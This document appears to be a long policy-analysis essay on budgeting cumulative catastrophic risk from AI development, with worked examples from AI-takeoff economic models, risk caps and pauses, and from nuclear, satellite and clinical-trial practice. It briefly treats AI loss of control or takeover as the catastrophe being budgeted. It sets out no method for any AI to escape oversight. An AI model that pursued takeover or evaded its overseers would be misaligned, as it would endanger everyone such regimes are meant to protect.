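Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers handle the remaining risk in stages. The tests justify about six months of flying with a small fleet, and six months without a failure then justify the next six with a larger one. They offered this as a hypothesis about what certifiers already do and proposed to check it with them. An AI regulator could do the same, but an airliner's software changes little from one half-year to the next, whereas a new AI model may fail in ways its predecessor could not. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which studies autonomous vehicles, similarly describes part of its approach as "a first approximation" because the machine-learning core changes over time, and so do the failures that the safety subsystem has to tolerate.

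Safe periods may also be too alike to count separately. A company that spends ten months doing the same tasks for the same cautious customers learns much less than it would from ten varied months. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independent tests can make assessors very overconfident as successes accumulate. When assessors doubt the assumption, further successes can eventually lower their confidence that the failure rate is below the required bound. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this cannot happen if the system might be perfect.

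A more philosophical objection is that survival is no evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that history gives us no confidence in probability estimates for events that would certainly have wiped us out. Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He imagines a Martian who faces no danger and watches the Earth survive many generations of possible supervolcanoes. She should conclude that deadly eruptions are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times should conclude that heads is unlikely. Thomas argues that an Earthling with the same information should agree with her, because what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could easily have had different evidence.

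Thomas seems right, and the dispute matters less for an allowance that starts today, because the people who set it already exist and their forecast of 44.6 percent follows from the two cases alone. Only the falling sequence of period risks compounds to that forecast, so entering 10 percent again after each survived period would contradict the starting estimate.

### Revising entries already in the account

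Survival lowers future entries but gives no reason to revise past ones. After ten survived periods, the risk in the next one is 1.9 percent. If the regulator replaced all ten past entries with that figure, the total would drop from 44.6 to 17.8 percent, even though the world had faced the same dangers.

Evidence about past periods is harder to handle. Suppose five periods have passed, the account stands at 33.6 percent, and an audit reveals whether development was safe or dangerous all along. The regulator can *restate* the account, recalculating past entries as if the audit's result had been known from the start. The total then becomes 67.2 percent if development was dangerous and 0 if it was safe. Or the regulator can leave the account *as booked* at 33.6 percent and use the result only for future entries.

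Restating past risk after an audit can break a 50 percent allowance, even though it sounds more accurate. If the audit finds danger, the regulator stops development, but the world has already run a 67.2 percent risk. If the audit finds safety, developers get the full 50 percent back. If they then use all of it, the total risk judged from the outset is the average of 67.2 and 50, or 58.6 percent. Under the as-booked rule, developers may take a further 24.7 percent risk whatever the audit finds, and the total judged from the outset is at most 50 percent.

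This holds for any kind of evidence. Each surviving world has a weight of one divided by the product of its booked survival fractions, and each ended world has a weight of zero. In every period, the weight lost when worlds end equals the weight the survivors gain, so the average weight stays at 1. If every account stays within an allowance of A, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − A), so at least a fraction 1 − A of the worlds must survive for the average to be 1.

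The proof requires each entry to be the right probability given what people knew when they made it. A developer who privately expected a 4 percent risk each year but recorded 2 percent would break that condition. After three years the account would show 5.9 percent, when the correct total of 11.5 percent would already exceed a 10 percent allowance. If past entries could never change, developers would have an incentive to underestimate. A workable rule would be to restate entries that were wrong on the evidence available at the time and leave the others unchanged. Similarly, in financial accounting, companies restate earlier figures to correct errors but apply a changed estimate only from then on.

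*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows how assessors can revise the future entries. In its example, a safety function must disengage a machine-learning perception system on demand. The assessors first estimate from pre-deployment evidence how reliably this happens, then update the estimate with the record of successes and failures in operation. They feed the result back through the original risk model to get the current level of risk.

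### Links between developers and between causes

A shared unknown can link the risks of different companies as well as different periods. Two developers who each run a 20 percent risk in the same year, as in the earlier example, produce a total of 36 percent only if the risks are independent. If both rely on the same safety technique, and any flaw in it would lead to catastrophe at both, they share a single risk and the total is 20 percent. The risks are mutually exclusive if only the first company to reach some capability can cause the catastrophe. If each company then has a 20 percent chance of being first and causing it, the total is 40 percent.

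The two log-survival losses add up to 0.446 in all of these cases, which is right only if the risks are independent. If they are exclusive, the true loss is 0.511, so a regulator who added the two entries would permit more risk than the allowance. The plain sum of probabilities avoids this error because, by the union bound, it is never less than the total risk. This is an advantage when nobody knows how the risks are linked.

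The exact method works again if the second company's entry is its risk given that the first has not caused a catastrophe. That entry is 0 for identical risks, 20 percent for independent ones and 25 percent for exclusive ones. However, the entries depend on the order in which the regulator counts the companies. When the risks are identical, the company counted first is assigned all of the risk. Log-survival loss divided an allowance between companies regardless of order only because their risks were independent.

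When risks are small, it hardly matters whether they are independent or exclusive, but it still matters whether they are independent or identical. Two risks of 1 percent total 2 percent if they are exclusive, 1.99 percent if they are independent and 1 percent if they are identical. Suppose five companies run exactly at the proposed cap of 1 percent per company per month for a year. If all the risks are independent, the total is 45.3 percent. If the five companies share a single danger each month, and the months are independent, the total is 11.4 percent. A regulator would have to understand the companies' technology to know which total applies.

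The same problem arises between causes, such as loss of control over AI and an engineered pandemic. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds the risk of a biological catastrophe to all other risk, assuming for simplicity that they don't both happen in the same century. With risks of 5 and 15 percent, this gives 20 percent, while independence would give 19.25. Assessors who don't know how the risks are linked can compute bounds on the total, using methods summarised by Ferson, Nelsen, Hajagos and colleagues. In the simplest case, the total is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of the risks.

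### Constant and declining hazard

Thorstad mainly criticizes the step from a long-run total to the risk in any one century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that even if humanity stays on Earth at a population of one billion, about 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake over the next billion years. Cutting the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸, or a millionth of a percentage point, would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

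Thorstad calls this misleading because a billion years is ten million centuries and each has its own risk. If the risk is r in every century, the probability that humanity survives them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, which doesn't affect the argument.) Many of the researchers he is answering put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent, so this seemingly tiny change in the total would require the risk per century to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

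The calculation is sound if the risk is constant. A commenter on Thorstad's blog version of the argument proposed a different curve, with ten centuries at a 10 percent risk and then one in a million per century from then on. That gives humanity about a 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of surviving a billion years, which is 1,600 times the figure Thorstad started from. The average risk per century is still about one in a million, but the risk in the present century is 10 percent, as high as many people fear. The commenter gave a scenario of this kind a probability of at least 5 percent. At 5 percent, the overall chance of survival would be about 80 times Thorstad's figure, even if survival were impossible in every other scenario. Over a long enough span, a small probability of lasting safety adds more to the overall chance of survival than a large probability of constant danger, for the same reason that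 the safe worlds came to account for most of the survival probability in the table above.

Thorstad accepts that much depends on what he calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the view that today's danger is temporary and that humanity will stay safe for good once it has passed. Supporters therefore have to explain what would reduce the danger. One participant in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the falling hazard in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner to two assumptions, that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so fast enough. If either is false, the hazard may never settle at a low level.

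*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives another argument against assuming a constant rate. The Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year. That gives a plausible 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, whereas compounding the average rate of 0.055 percent would give 0.4 percent. Uncertainty between two constant rates makes the effective rate fall over time toward the lower of the two, even if the hazard itself never declines.

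The critique also distinguishes lasting dangers from those that civilisation passes through once. Asteroids are a threat in every century, but superintelligent AI might kill everyone during its arrival or not at all. Modelling a one-time danger as a yearly rate that continues for ever counts it repeatedly.

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, so the hazard rate has to fall fast enough. If the rate starts at 0.1 a century and halves every century, the cumulative hazard never passes 0.2 and humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. In Sozou's case the effective rate also falls, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit and eventual extinction is certain.

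Nobody has data on which hazard curve is right. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using the same expert forecasts with three hazard structures. The median estimate ranged from about 0.01, in a case labelled post-alignment, to about 0.49. This range was wider than the uncertainty within any single model, so the result depended more on the choice of structure than on the evidence. If the risk were the same every century, 0.49 would mean 6.5 percent a century and 0.01 would mean 0.1 percent.

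Thorstad's remaining objection is that people alive now may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but can do much less about the risk a million centuries away. This objection largely doesn't apply to an allowance for the next 30 months of AI development, because the people who set it can also enforce it. A government that set an allowance for a thousand years would have to guess how the hazard will change over that time before it could decide how much of the total to allot to this decade.

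## Economic models of AI development that use cumulative hazard

Governments can partly control the hazard curve for AI. They can slow or pause development, or make companies move computing power into safety research, and each of these changes the hazard in every later month. To compare the resulting paths, economists need a measure of danger that adds up along each one, and the main models use cumulative hazard.

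### Counting by technology level instead of by date

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach their main result by adding up the area under the hazard curve by technology level instead of by date. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which always rises. They can therefore multiply the hazard rate at each level by the time the world spends there and sum the results.

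Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technological development with a hazard rate of 0.02 a year. Taking ten years adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard, which means an 18.1 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking five years adds 0.1, which means a 9.5 percent chance. Moving faster through a dangerous stage lowers its total risk, even if doing so raises the hazard rate in the short run by bringing the worst years forward.

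If the total area is infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves it infinite, although a permanent one can sometimes make it finite. Stopping is the worst policy in this model because technology then stays forever at a level with a positive hazard rate, which makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

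They also give an example where acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Suppose some safety tools improve with the calendar, however fast technology moves, so that the hazard rate is the technology level divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 13.5 percent. If it grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance is zero. So the case for speed applies only if acceleration brings forward everything that affects the hazard, including the safety tools. Accelerating AI capabilities alone might not do that.

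In the second part of their paper, a planner chooses how much danger to accept. The planner can choose to use only a fraction x of what technology makes possible, which lowers both consumption and the hazard rate. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the technology level times x². If technology doubles and the planner halves x, consumption stays the same and the hazard rate falls by half. As the planner becomes richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so under some conditions the hazard rate rises at first and then falls towards zero. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the conclusion more strongly, saying that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

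In this model, the total risk results from the planner's choices, and a planner who cares little about the distant future can accept a large total. A risk allowance, which the model does not include, would fix the total first and leave the planner to decide how to use it.

### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. *State risk* accrues with the time spent in a dangerous condition, and *step risk* accrues with each advance, however fast it is made. Gan compares them to a mountain climb, where each day spent high up carries some danger and so does each stretch climbed. A slower climber faces more state risk but the same step risk.

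Suppose a company plans to develop four models, one after another. Operating the latest model adds 0.01 a month to the cumulative hazard, and each new model adds 0.05 when the company trains and releases it.

| Months spent on each model | State hazard | Step hazard | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 27.4% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 35.6% |
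| 12 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 49.3% |

The step hazard is the same in every row. If the company takes longer but learns nothing useful in the extra time, the only effect is more months of state hazard. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on what people do with the time.

Speed leaves step risk unchanged only if the danger of each advance does not depend on how many others happen at once. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business strategy essay, quotes the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* on this point. If the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, so that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard, faster growth raises step risk. For example, if the hazard rises with the square of the pace, twelve months at normal pace with a hazard of 0.01 a month add 0.12 to the cumulative hazard. The same progress made in six months at double pace, with a hazard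 of 0.04 a month, adds 0.24.

In that case, one speed minimizes the cumulative hazard per unit of progress. If the state hazard is h a month and the step hazard is k times the square of the pace v, each unit of progress takes 1/v months and adds h/v + kv to the cumulative hazard. This sum is lowest when v is the square root of h/k, which is positive whenever there is any state hazard. This matches the passage's conclusion that the risk-minimizing growth rate may be finite but is never zero.

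### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Gan's working papers of October and November 2026 apply this accounting to AI companies. Their economic model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. Stronger models speed up capability research, so progress accelerates.

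The hazard rate at any moment is the sum of the current model's state hazard and the step hazard of the progress being made, multiplied by e^(−K), where K is the accumulated stock of safety knowledge. K is measured in natural-log units, as cumulative hazard is, so adding 0.693 to K halves the hazard of every later model.

The most important inputs are the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures of a 75 percent risk over an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and around 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk as judged by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumes, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months, that half of the hazard is state hazard, and that three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range.

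With these inputs, the hazard rate at full speed rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard of 1.386 accrues in the last three months. The rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A month at a rate of 1.20 carries a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, but reading the rate as a monthly risk would give 120 percent.

### What a pause buys

Suppose the company stops advancing for the first twelve months and keeps 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, as it would at full speed. Each month of that research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. After twelve months, later hazard is 35.6 percent of what it would have been, falling from 1.386 to 0.493. The company still uses its existing model during the pause, which adds 0.018, so waiting uses up some of the allowance, whereas an oil owner who waits loses no oil. The total is 0.511, which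 converts to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The 40 percent was an input to the calculation, so the result is not evidence that a year's pause almost halves the risk. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research at 8.3 percent a month so that a twelve-month pause would produce it. Gan also chose to treat the assessors' regime as a pause and to assume that computing power stands still during it. The calculation shows how productive safety research would have to be for the AI Futures Project's two figures to be consistent. It gives no evidence that safety research is that productive, and Gan writes that nobody has measured its productivity in units of hazard.

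The model is more informative about timing, because the timing results were not fitted. A month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by the month's safety learning times the remaining hazard, but adds the hazard of keeping the current model for that month. At the start, the learning rate is 0.086 and the remaining hazard is 1.386, so a month's pause removes 0.119 and adds 0.002, a net reduction of 0.117. Later, less hazard remains and the current model is more dangerous to keep, so after month 15.9 another month of pause raises the total risk.

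More safety research makes a pause more valuable. If the company moves its capability research into safety for the twelve months, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, and a pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15 percent. A later pause is better if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and, in addition, half of what the company learns early no longer applies to the final models. The best starting date then moves from the first month to month 9.2, when the pause cuts the probability by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. This small gain depends on the regulator still being willing to impose the pause nine months into a race.

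Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe. If safety research produces nothing, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. A rule that lets researchers use only models at least 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the state hazard is highest.

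A pause can lower total hazard even if nothing is learned during it, provided computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard while the company waits. The company then has more chips and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which cuts hazard by 0.201. This assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, as in the convex case, the rush after the pause could add more hazard than the pause avoids. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, since computing power left unused under an agreement could allow a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

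### Why cumulative hazard suits these models

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety, mostly early. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. The first reduction is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the policy cuts cumulative hazard by nearly half in both cases, from 1.386 to 0.713 and from 0.288 to 0.151. Safety knowledge multiplies the hazard by the same factor however large the hazard is, so the proportional cut barely depends on which starting risk is right.

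That is a reason to use cumulative hazard to compare safety measures whose starting risk is in dispute, but cumulative hazard is a poor guide to how much a measure is worth. Reducing it by 0.117 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 points when the rest of the path contributes 1.386, and by about 10 points when the rest contributes only 0.1. The reduction is smaller in the first case because catastrophe is likely even without the danger removed. A regulator with an allowance should therefore track it in cumulative hazard, or in log-survival loss for sudden risks, and convert to probability when deciding whether the benefits are worth it.

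### A monthly cap worked through

The AI Futures Project's fourth and preferred option for pacing AI would cap each company's risk, for example at 1 percent per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate its risk for a specified future period, because nobody can measure this kind of risk after the fact. The regulator would then take a weighted average of their estimates.

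If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, adding the risks over those 54 company-months would give 54 percent. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. That is close to the 40 percent that the AI Futures Project hopes its regime could achieve, which explains why the project describes 1 percent a month as roughly the average risk each company would run. A regulator with a 50 percent allowance who added the monthly risks would stop all three companies after month 16, when the combined risk was 38 percent.

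The regime is supposed to slow companies down, however, and slower companies run the monthly risk for more months. If the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18, the same 1 percent applies to 90 company-months and compounds to about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require an average of 0.57 percent a month. The cap would also be above the average, because the AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the late ones and would set the cap for the late ones. A 2 percent cap would allow a total of up to 66 percent over the original 18 months.

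Gan's calibrated ceiling on monthly hazard limits total risk only loosely. It is 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Companies that stayed exactly at the ceiling for the 30 months that the deadline allows would run a 77.2 percent risk, which is more than the 75 percent of an unregulated takeoff. Gan's simulated risk is far lower, at 8 percent for one policy that meets the ceiling even if safety research is about a third less productive than assumed. Under that policy, companies spend the first year entirely on safety research, and their hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. The total risk is low because of this schedule, and the ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total.

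The problem gets worse as safety research gets harder. If the research is half as productive as assumed, companies that must slow down until they meet the ceiling fall 25 months behind the full-speed schedule. If it is a quarter as productive, they fall 52 months behind. The ceiling alone would permit a total risk of up to 88 percent over the first delay and up to 97 percent over the second. In Gan's simulation at half the assumed productivity, the ceiling limits risk each month but raises the overall probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points compared with full speed, because companies spend longer operating dangerous models.

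A cap on cumulative hazard would not have this problem. Gan notes that it would bound the probability directly, but that finishing before a rival catches up would still be difficult. If companies reached the cap before the takeoff ended, they would have to stop altogether. The cap would mean little if their existing models kept adding hazard afterwards.

### How the unit changes optimal spending

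The choice of unit also affects how much risk the holder of an allowance should take in each period. Suppose that taking a risk of h in a period brings a benefit b(h), which rises with h but by less for each extra point of risk. A planner discounts benefits by a factor β per period, so with β = 0.9 a benefit next period counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. The derivative b′(h) is the extra benefit from a little more risk, and μ is the value to the planner of a slightly larger allowance.

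If the rule adds up the period risks, the best plan satisfies

β^t b′(h) = μ

in every period t. The last bit of risk must bring the same discounted benefit in each period, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving some risk to a better one. Undiscounted, the extra benefit rises by a factor of 1/β each period, just as Hotelling's oil price rises at the rate of interest.

If the rule adds up log-survival losses, the condition becomes

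β^t b′(h)(1 − h) = μ

The extra factor appears because −ln(1 − h) rises faster as h grows. Adding a percentage point of risk uses about 1.01 points of the stock when the risk is 1 percent, and about 2 when it is 50 percent. So the last percentage point of a 50 percent risk has to bring almost twice the benefit of the last percentage point of a 1 percent risk taken in the same period, whereas the summed rule requires the same benefit from both.

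The log-survival rule therefore favours many small risks over one large one. Suppose each percentage point of risk brings one unit of benefit, with no discounting, and the allowance is 50 percent. The summed rule gives 50 units however the planner divides the risk. Under the log-survival rule, one risk of 50 percent brings 50 units, two risks of 29.3 percent bring 58.6, and 68 risks of 1 percent bring 68.

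This advantage is overstated, because it counts the benefits of later gambles in full even though a catastrophe may happen first. If we weight each benefit by the probability of surviving to its period, the total is the sum of the first-occurrence probabilities, which is 50 units however the planner divides a fully used allowance. Splitting the risk then helps only for other reasons, such as diminishing returns or learning from each step.

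### When benefits require survival

With two periods and benefits that arrive only if the world has survived to enjoy them, the planner maximizes b(h₁) + β(1 − h₁)b(h₂). The first period's benefit arrives in any case, and the second period's arrives if there was no catastrophe in the first. With log-survival loss as the unit, the best plan satisfies

b′(h₁) = βb(h₂) + βb′(h₂)(1 − h₂)

The left side is the gain from taking a little more risk now. The right side has two drawbacks of taking that risk. The first is the chance of losing everything the second period would have brought, which a sensible planner would count even without an allowance. The second is that less of the allowance is left for the second period.

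Per unit of added risk, a small increase in the first period yields a gain of b′(h₁) − βb(h₂) and uses 1/(1 − h₁) of the allowance, while a small increase in the second yields β(1 − h₁)b′(h₂) and uses 1/(1 − h₂). The best plan has the same gain per unit of allowance in both periods, so setting the two ratios equal and dividing by 1 − h₁ gives the formula. If the allowance is measured in summed period risks, the same steps give b′(h₁) = βb(h₂) + βb′(h₂)(1 − h₁). Only the last factor differs, so if the two period risks are equal, the conditions are identical and the unit affects only how much risk the allowance permits.

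The table gives the best plans for a 50 percent allowance, a discount factor of 0.9 and a benefit equal to the square root of the risk.

| Unit subtracted from the allowance | Benefits arrive regardless: first period, second period | Benefits require survival: first period, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Summed period risks | 27.6%, 22.4% | 18.7%, 31.3% |
| Log-survival loss | 31.0%, 27.6% | 23.6%, 34.6% |

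Changing the unit shifts each period's risk by 3 to 5 percentage points. Making benefits depend on survival shifts it by 7 to 9 points and reverses the order, so that the larger risk comes second. With a 10 percent allowance and benefits that arrive even after a catastrophe, the summed rule gives risks of 5.5 and 4.5 percent, and the log-survival rule gives 5.6 and 4.6 percent. At this allowance, choosing the wrong unit is a much smaller mistake than ignoring that catastrophe destroys later benefits.

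The second risk is large partly because nothing after the second period has value in the model, so the allowance is the planner's only reason to avoid dying in that period. A planner who valued the following centuries would subtract that value from the benefits of both risks, and might not want to use the whole allowance.

### Limits of the calibrated models

Gan's results about which promises a regulator can keep do not depend on the 75 percent figure. If the probability at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, the ceiling that uses up the year's lead shrinks in proportion, and the required productivity of safety research stays the same. This makes the results more robust, but it also means that a regulator cannot use the model to judge whether 75 or 5 percent is closer to the truth. An allowance of 10 percent would be hard to meet if the probability is 75 percent and would permit full speed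 if it is 5 percent.

The model assumes that danger ends when the takeoff does, for instance because the most capable AI, if it is still under control, helps keep its successors safe. It also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can see the hazard rate. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors and doubts that it is easy to build an institution that can resist. A single optimistic estimate would lower the recorded risk and leave room for more risk later.

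One country's cumulative risk can also fall while the world's rises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and copies part of the leader's progress. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on the leader's companies lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the global one, because the rival catches up late in the takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. Both countries could pause together, but growing computing power shortens the time each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. Under the paper's assumed costs and payoffs, an agreement holds voluntarily for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both countries also commit to verified safety research. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause.

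A 75 percent forecast of catastrophe may average over a safe case and a dangerous one, and a single cumulative hazard of 1.386 then misstates the value of safety research. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that development is safe and an 80 percent chance that it carries a cumulative hazard of 2.77. The overall probability of catastrophe is again 75 percent. A year of safety research that leaves 35.6 percent of the hazard would lower that probability to 50 percent, compared with 39 percent if the hazard were known to be 1.386 (both figures leave out the small risk of waiting). A regulator who wants to know how much a pause would reduce the risk therefore needs the forecasters' separate scenarios as well as their average.

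## How existing risk accounts do the arithmetic: nuclear plants, satellites, clinical trials and AI frameworks

Engineers and regulators in several fields already track accumulating risk. Their limits range from one chance in 100,000 to 5 percent, far below the 40 to 75 percent in Gan's scenarios. Small limits let them use arithmetic shortcuts that an AI regulator might not be able to use.

### Nuclear plants: rate multiplied by time

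A nuclear plant has spare safety equipment, so one pump can fail or be taken out for maintenance without leaving the reactor unprotected. While the pump is out, though, an accident is more likely to damage the reactor core. The plant's operating rules therefore set a *completion time*, often a few days, within which the operator must restore the equipment or begin shutting down.

A fixed time doesn't account for what else is out of service that week. A draft guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade body, proposed replacing the fixed time with a flexible one calculated from the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the idea, and its staff use the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* as the template when a plant applies to join the scheme.

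The account counts the added probability of core damage, above the plant's level in normal operation. NRC staff, commenting on a draft of the industry guideline, put the maximum at 10⁻⁵, or one chance in 100,000, with a second limit of 10⁻⁶ for a large early release of radioactive material. The model evaluation bases the calculated time on the same two quantities. The examples here assume that these draft-stage limits still hold.

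Suppose taking a pump out of service raises the rate of core damage by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to the cumulative hazard, so dividing it by the added rate gives the operator 0.067 years, or 24 days, to fix the pump. If a backup generator also fails on day 10, the added rate rises to 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The first ten days used 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ of the limit, and the remaining 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ lasts only 3.6 days at the new rate, so the deadline moves up to day 13.6.

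The operator must recalculate the time before a planned change to the plant. After an unplanned change, the operator must do so within twelve hours or the ordinary completion time, whichever is shorter. Twelve hours with both the pump and the generator out would use about 8 percent of the limit.

The calculated time cannot exceed 30 days. If the added rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the risk limit alone would allow 73 days, so the cap leaves more than half of that limit unused. The cap makes the scheme less efficient if the risk estimates are right, but it still limits the outage if they are too low.

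When the time runs out, the operator must start shutting the reactor down. In the template's example, the plant has 6 hours to reach the first stage of shutdown and 36 hours to reach a deeper one. The operator may not use the scheme if the equipment failures have left a system unable to do its job, however small the calculated risk. NRC staff treat this restriction as part of defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single layer of protection.

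Another rule deals with linked failures. If one pump fails for an unknown reason, an identical pump may have the same fault. An operator who has not finished investigating by the end of the ordinary completion time must either raise the risk estimate to allow for a shared cause or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment. AI developers that rely on the same safety technique may also share a fault, and a regulator could copy the rule without knowing exactly how their risks are linked.

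A cumulative hazard of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a probability slightly below 10⁻⁵, so an operator who compares the hazard directly with a probability limit of 10⁻⁵ stops slightly early. The difference is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or five millionths of the limit. Converting exactly would allow about ten more seconds in the 24-day outage.

The limit applies to one outage at a time. A plant that used all of it in ten separate outages would add about 10⁻⁴ to its probability of core damage, and the completion-time calculation would not prevent this. The cumulative effect of the change is assessed separately, in the evaluation of the plant's application.

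### Satellites: sums and products

A satellite's collision risk is concentrated in close approaches to other objects, each lasting a fraction of a second. Tracking systems predict these approaches, and analysts estimate the probability of a collision for each. NASA's usual threshold for considering a manoeuvre is one in 10,000 for a single close approach. Its standard for limiting orbital debris also requires a spacecraft's cumulative probability of hitting a large object to stay below one in 1,000 over its whole time in orbit.

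Suppose a satellite has three close approaches in a week, with collision probabilities of 5, 8 and 9 in 100,000, all below the manoeuvre threshold. Adding them gives a total of 22 in 100,000. Multiplying the three chances of survival and subtracting the result from one gives 21.998 in 100,000. The two totals differ by less than one part in ten thousand, and uncertainty about where the objects in each approach will be matters far more.

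But it matters a great deal whether the operator adds the risks at all. If a satellite had one approach a month, each with a risk of 9 in 100,000, no single approach would reach the threshold for a manoeuvre. The total risk after ten years would still be 1.07 percent, more than ten times the lifetime limit. The plain sum gives 1.08 percent, so either method would show that the total exceeds the limit.

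The two methods give noticeably different results for a whole fleet. If 1,000 satellites each have a one in 1,000 lifetime risk of collision and the risks are independent, the risks sum to 100 percent, but the probability of at least one collision is 63 percent. The sum gives the average number of collisions, in this case one, which is the right figure for budgeting replacements because the company keeps operating after losing a satellite and can lose another.

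An operator running short of allowance can also use less of it by making a small manoeuvre, which takes fuel but can make the collision probability of an approach negligible. Safety research plays a similar role in Gan's model by lowering the hazard of later AI models, but an operator can check the effect of a manoeuvre by tracking the satellite's new orbit.

### Clinical trials: an allowance for false positives

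A drug that does nothing can still appear to work in a trial by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent probability of this false positive. They also want to look at the results before the trial ends, to stop early if the drug clearly works, but each look adds another chance of a false positive.

If researchers test an ineffective drug at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced looks, the probability of at least one false positive is about 14 percent. Adding the five risks gives 25 percent, and compounding them as if they were independent gives 22.6 percent. Both are far too high because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results are correlated.

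The statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this with an *alpha-spending function*, where alpha is the allowed probability of a false positive. The function rises from zero to 5 percent as the trial collects its data. At each look, the amount it has risen since the previous look is the allowed probability that a false positive first occurs at that look. The researchers then calculate how strong the evidence must be to give exactly that probability.

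For example, a trial might have two analyses, one at half the data and one at the end, and a function that rises linearly.

| | First look | Second look | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount spent (first-occurrence probability) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Period risk, given no false positive so far | 2.5% | 2.56% | 5.06% |
| Chance of a false positive if this were the only look | 2.5% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

Only the first row adds up to the true total. The bottom row gives the significance threshold for each test. The second test can have a looser threshold than 2.5 percent because many of its false positives would already have appeared at the first look, and the trial would have stopped there.

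A more cautious researcher could ignore the correlation between the two looks and test each at the 2.5 percent level. By the union bound, the total chance of a false positive is then at most 5 percent. The actual chance is only 4.3 percent, so about a seventh of the allowance goes unused. If the two tests were independent, the chance would be 4.94 percent, so nearly all of the unused allowance comes from the correlation. Very little comes from compounding, even though the allowance is 5,000 times the nuclear one.

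The function depends on the share of the data collected, not on the calendar date. Researchers can add or move a look without changing the total, as long as they fix the function in advance and do not use the results to decide when to look. They can also save most of the allowance for the end. One common function allows about 0.3 percent to be spent by the halfway point. A similar schedule for AI could be indexed to capability, so that a company that moved faster would not receive more allowance per step.

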